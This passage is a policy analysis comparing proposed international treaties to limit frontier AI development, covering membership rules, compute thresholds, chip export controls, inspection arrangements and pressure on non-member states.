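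A long-lasting ban cannot leave even 1% of compute uncovered if outsiders can keep adding chips. Three million H200s, the number McGuire considered for one year of exports to China, would be about 7% of the present stock and could complete the Grok 4 run in five days. Besides cutting off finished chips, the coalition would have to restrict chipmaking equipment and parts, because Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year using Chinese memory, and those could complete the run in a month.

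Denying outsiders new chips still leaves them the chips they already have. That stock would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to offset algorithmic progress of 3× a year, and by nine-tenths to offset 10×. AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI, so they would wear out too slowly. A lasting ban would therefore need outsiders to give up their existing chips or accept inspections of them, unless the ban itself slowed the search for better training methods.

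## Participation rules in AI agreements and proposals

Few states would give up their chips, or accept inspections of them, without knowing which other states had to do the same. AI treaty drafts since 2023 differ widely in which states they require at the start. Some would start with any two states, others only with the United States and China, and one proposal does not require either country.

### Any two states

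*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two states, such as Malta and Luxembourg, could bring it into force. It would bind each later member 30 days after that state ratified. Members would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP.

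Under this rule no state has a veto, and willing governments could start building inspection systems early. But the rule gives a leading state no assurance about its rivals. If the United States ratified just after Malta, it would have to stop its laboratories 60 days later while China's continued. The United States could withdraw, but only with six months' notice. The draft also doesn't restrict chip sales to non-members, so other states would lose little by waiting to join.

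Members would also have to switch off models that millions of people already use, because the ban covers possessing and using large models as well as training them. Grok 4, for example, was trained with about 500 times the permitted compute.

### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues ask less of members in this respect. They would also ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but people could keep using today's models, and developers could train an existing model further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP in any member state would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

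Members would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so it would be hard to break the training ban with a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP, where the approval rule begins, in 18 days.

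The United States and China would also run the agreement. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and they would fund its regular budget. Either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Together they could amend the text, while other members could only recommend amendments. Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without both countries, and they want a group of decision-makers small enough to respond quickly as AI changes.

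This arrangement weakens inspection of the two countries that matter most, because surprise inspections need the council's consensus and either country could block one at its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by a conference of all member states. A majority of the council could order an inspection, and any member state could block an amendment to the main text. Small states would have more reason to join, but the United States and China would have less, because the other council members could outvote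 them even when the two agreed.

Neither text says how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. Both refer to the date on which it takes effect, but their closing articles cover only revision, duration and withdrawal. In practice, the two-member council amounts to a named-state rule, because it could not make decisions if either country stayed out.

Scher and colleagues describe hypothetical stages by which the United States and China might reach a binding agreement. Their leaders would first promise not to use AI to start cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals' networks, building on a 2024 understanding that keeps AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The two governments would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including the location of data centres, and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they would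 test inspection methods and bring in other countries, and the binding agreement would follow in the fourth. This sequence lets each side test the other before either is bound, but the stock of chips to monitor would keep growing in the meantime.

Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving Miotti's. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States would lose most of the world's largest stock of AI chips. This requirement could deter a cautious government, but a state that had decided to race would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first unless it feared what the others would do.

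### Would rivals really cooperate?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union. If the leaders of two rival states believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, they would have a comparable reason to cooperate.

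These cases are good evidence that mistrust need not prevent an alliance, but they are less encouraging about timing. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in June 1941, whereas an AI agreement would have to form before the attack. A state might also cheat by secretly building a superintelligence that it hoped to control, whereas a wartime ally could not hope to gain control of the enemy's army by cheating. MIRI acknowledges possible objections that the threat is unclear, impossible to defeat or not external, and expects the threat to become clearer with time.

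A milder treaty might get started even if governments feared AI less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty that would also need both the United States and China to be effective, but would not halt development at the outset. Government AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold during training. Members would have to pause a model's development only if the institutes judged its risks unacceptable.

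Recruiting members to this treaty should be easier because a government would give up little when it joined. The hard decision would come when the institutes told a leading laboratory to stop and its government had to enforce the order. Members would also have to trust one another's tests, because an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country. When the review appeared in early 2025, China had no official national institute and five Chinese bodies shared similar functions, so the treaty would have to specify whose judgement counted for China.

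The same review describes framework conventions as a way to vary membership by subject. States first join a treaty with general aims and then negotiate protocols with specific duties. One proposal lists nine possible protocols. A government could, for example, accept the protocol on incident reports and stay out of the one on training limits. That would raise the number of members, but the total would include states not covered by the training limits.

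### The case that partial adoption can work

MIRI accepts that a pause cannot eliminate the risk without global coverage, but argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could still detect and slow outside projects, and disrupt them if necessary.

Countries outside such a coalition can cause problems for it even if they never train a dangerous model. Members have to pay to monitor them, and a member could secretly move forbidden research to their territory. Companies in those countries could also sell AI services more cheaply because they would have no safety rules to follow, and companies in member countries would then lobby their governments to leave.

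Under MIRI's proposal, new members would get access to supervised compute and help with the costs of monitoring. Founding members would pay most of those costs in the early years, so small countries could join more cheaply later. States that stayed out would get no chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere in the world.

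That last rule matters because a country does not need many chips to attract researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If a few hundred of these people moved to a non-member, they could speed up its work considerably without changing the coalition's share of compute. Participation rules for an agreement that restricts research therefore need to account for its coverage of researchers as well as chips.

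The argument for partial adoption is strongest for states that have few chips today, because with China in the coalition they would have nowhere else to buy more. It is weaker for the first months of an agreement, because countries other than the United States and China already have roughly 7.9 million H100-equivalents, which an export ban would not remove. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and expects their dependence on American or Chinese trade to persuade them.

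MIRI's comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the standard too low. MIRI says adherence should ideally at least match the treaty's, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons despite the treaty. By MIRI's own account, one outside AI project that crossed the line could make everyone else's restraint pointless.

### Starting without either superpower

A 2025 proposal would let middle powers start a treaty by themselves. The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would probably meet both thresholds. The EU has a little under a fifth of world output and India has a little under a fifth of the world's people, so each could make up the other's shortfall.

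This treaty is deliberately designed so that no country could block it, since doing so would take more than 80% of one of the two totals. A middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence or make the United States or China stop. Its usual alternative is to ally with one of them and hope that the winner respects its independence, but it still has little say over whether its ally causes a catastrophe.

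The threshold is meant to protect early signatories by letting them show that they are willing to act without yet antagonising a superpower or bearing the economic cost of trade restrictions too weak to matter. Once the treaty took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, penalties would rise from sanctions to an embargo and then to complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could claim a right of self-defence. The proposal's supporters hope that the superpowers would eventually compete to join, because once one joined, the coalition would put pressure on the other.

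The 20% figures measure economic and political weight, not compute coverage. The treaty could start with only a few per cent of the world's AI compute under its rules, and in that case it would achieve its aim only by changing non-members' behaviour.

Output and population are rough measures of a coalition's leverage over American AI companies. A coalition that included South Korea could threaten the supply of memory for American AI chips, while an equally rich one without any chip suppliers could do little more than refuse to buy AI services. Requiring one or two bottleneck suppliers to join would probably strengthen the treaty more than the population test does. But South Korea, the supplier with the most leverage over American companies, is also unusually exposed to American pressure because it relies on the United States for its defence.

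One critic made this objection more generally, pointing out that the United States could pressure members one at a time. The proposal assumes that members would share the harm from retaliation, but a superpower could concentrate it on a few of them. Suppose ten members each gain 3 units from the coalition, and a superpower can inflict 10 units of harm in total. If the harm is spread evenly, each member loses 1, so all ten stay. If the superpower aims all of it at one member, that member ends up 7 units worse off by staying than by leaving and getting nothing.

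The other nine members could keep the targeted member in the treaty by paying it 7, which would cost them about 0.8 each and leave them well ahead. The treaty would therefore benefit from a fund to compensate members under attack. The proposal's defenders conceded that the first version did not deal with the problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. A penalty above 7 would also work here, but a government that expected to be the target might refuse to join. The defenders added that the plan depends on middle powers being convinced of the danger. Payments would be less likely to keep in a government that fears losing its independence whoever wins the race.

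### A founding group of American allies

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement that would begin with the United States and its democratic allies in Europe and Asia. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing non-members from undermining the rules, chiefly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing. Most states that accepted all three commitments could join.

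This group is probably best placed to start soon. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. They already coordinate their export controls and would not have to wait for China's consent. They could immediately agree on tests and inspection methods that protect their own citizens, then invite other countries to join once the system was working. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips, which is a more immediate penalty than most treaties have.

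The promise of shared benefits is meant to make the controls acceptable to countries without an AI industry. O'Keefe warns that a state might take the benefits and then leave the agreement with the chips or models. Access to computing in a data centre abroad would be safer than a shipment of chips because the host could cut it off, though the recipient might value it less for the same reason.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and that states without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives every chip a unique number, then add records of each transfer and random audits.

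This should be easier to police than nuclear trade because the AI industry is more concentrated. Belfield reports that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

An import rule can put pressure on states without a minimum number of members, because each state that wants chips has a reason to qualify, whatever its neighbours do, as long as the suppliers keep to the rule. The rule is difficult to apply to the United States. Most American-designed chips come from Taiwan, so the United States is also an importer. If the agency refused to certify American regulation, Taiwan would have to withhold chips from the country it depends on for protection. The rule would therefore bind the United States only as long as its government wanted it to.

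*International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues that uses trade in AI products instead. An international organisation would certify states that met common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put most pressure on countries whose companies sell AI abroad, while Belfield's rule would mostly affect countries that buy chips. China increasingly makes its own chips but wants foreign customers for its models, so the threat to its AI exports might over time become more effective than Belfield's rule.

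Neither certification scheme has to exclude China. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, and notes that China has shown some willingness to keep competition in AI from causing a catastrophe. Under Belfield's longer plan, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together and leave agreements with adversaries until the final phase.

The Compute Coalition proposed by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy would draw on many of the same countries, but its purpose is to build AI infrastructure faster. It does not ask them to limit what their developers train, so a country's membership would be little evidence that it supports restraint.

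### What governments have accepted so far

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but signing does not oblige them to ratify.

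The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they and others use AI. Requiring five ratifications is sensible because a country that provides these protections helps its own people even if no other country follows. The convention leaves out national defence and sets no limit on training, so five ratifications would be almost no evidence of whether states would accept such a limit.

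The Paris Call of November 2026 commits its signatories to even less. The six states and ten companies that signed it promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The companies probably bring more compute to the Paris Call than the six governments do. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly 15% of the world's stock at the time. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and the American government has not committed to holding either company to its promise.

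On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera reported that he wanted independent oversight to support it. Almost every state could take part in such a framework, which would give it more legitimacy than an agreement among allies. However, a year is very little time for so many governments to negotiate, and the result could easily be similar to the Paris Call, but with more signatories.

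American officials have been hostile to this kind of plan. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China has been more welcoming, at least to new institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and China has generally favoured a central role for the UN. But Li's proposal emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI, which a government can support without accepting limits on its own laboratories.

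Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Even if that changed, the American objection to international bodies would affect the choice of treaty. A two-member council on which Washington had a veto would be easier to reconcile with that objection than a 15-member council that could outvote Washington. Most other governments would presumably prefer the larger council.

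### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Founding members needed | Aim | Pressure on outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | Any two states | Halt above 10^24 FLOP | No trade restrictions |
| Scher and colleagues | In practice, the US and China | Long halt | No chips; sanctions; force as a last resort |
| Middle-power proposal | 20% of world output and population | Prevent superintelligence | Trade restrictions, rising to isolation; self-defence |
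| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | The US and China | Audits, with pauses if needed | None specified |
| O'Keefe | The US and democratic allies | Safe development and shared benefits | Controls on chips and cloud computing |
| Belfield | No fixed number | Regulated development | No imports of advanced chips |

Much of the disagreement about membership comes from different aims. O'Keefe and Belfield would let members keep developing AI under supervision, so their coalition could stay ahead of China without including it. Scher and colleagues want members to stop, so their agreement must include China, whose laboratories could otherwise catch up.

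The proposals also differ in their assumptions about how quickly an outsider with few chips could catch up. Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous clusters, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across scattered sites changed that. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. Scher and colleagues are more concerned about algorithmic progress and would ban much of the research that drives it.

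With today's methods, a 16-chip cluster, the largest allowed under the limit, would need about five years to do the amount of training that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. If the compute required for a given capability falls threefold a year, the same cluster could match the results of that training in under seven months by the end of the second year. If it falls tenfold a year, 18 days would be enough. An agreement could tolerate many small outsiders at the threefold rate if it kept tightening its limits. At the tenfold rate, anyone with half a million dollars would soon be a concern, so the research ban would need nearly as much coverage as the limit on chips.

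The hardest disagreement to settle is whether pressure makes a holdout join the agreement or race to develop frontier AI. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a state that seeks dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues concede that severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Iran did accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but the United States left that deal three years later. The two cases suggest that pressure works better when a state can end it by complying and trusts the other side to keep its word.

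Whether a holdout joins also depends on how long it expects to need to reach superintelligence. Suppose sanctions cost it 5% of its yearly output each year, and it values its chance of winning the race at 20% of a year's output. It would endure the sanctions for up to four years, so it would race if it expected to succeed in two years but would do better to join if it expected to need ten. A critic of the middle-power proposal similarly argues that Washington and Beijing might accept enormous losses if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away.

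Denying a holdout chips could be more effective than a general embargo of equal cost, because it makes the race longer as well as more expensive. It works best before the holdout has stockpiled chips or built its own chip factories. If it comes late, it may persuade the holdout that its chance is about to disappear and that it should use the chips it has.

Using force carries the greatest risk of this kind. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would allow members to sabotage or bomb an outsider's AI facilities as a last resort, and members would agree not to treat such an attack as a provocation. That promise would bind only members, not a nuclear-armed outsider, which is the state most likely to be attacked.
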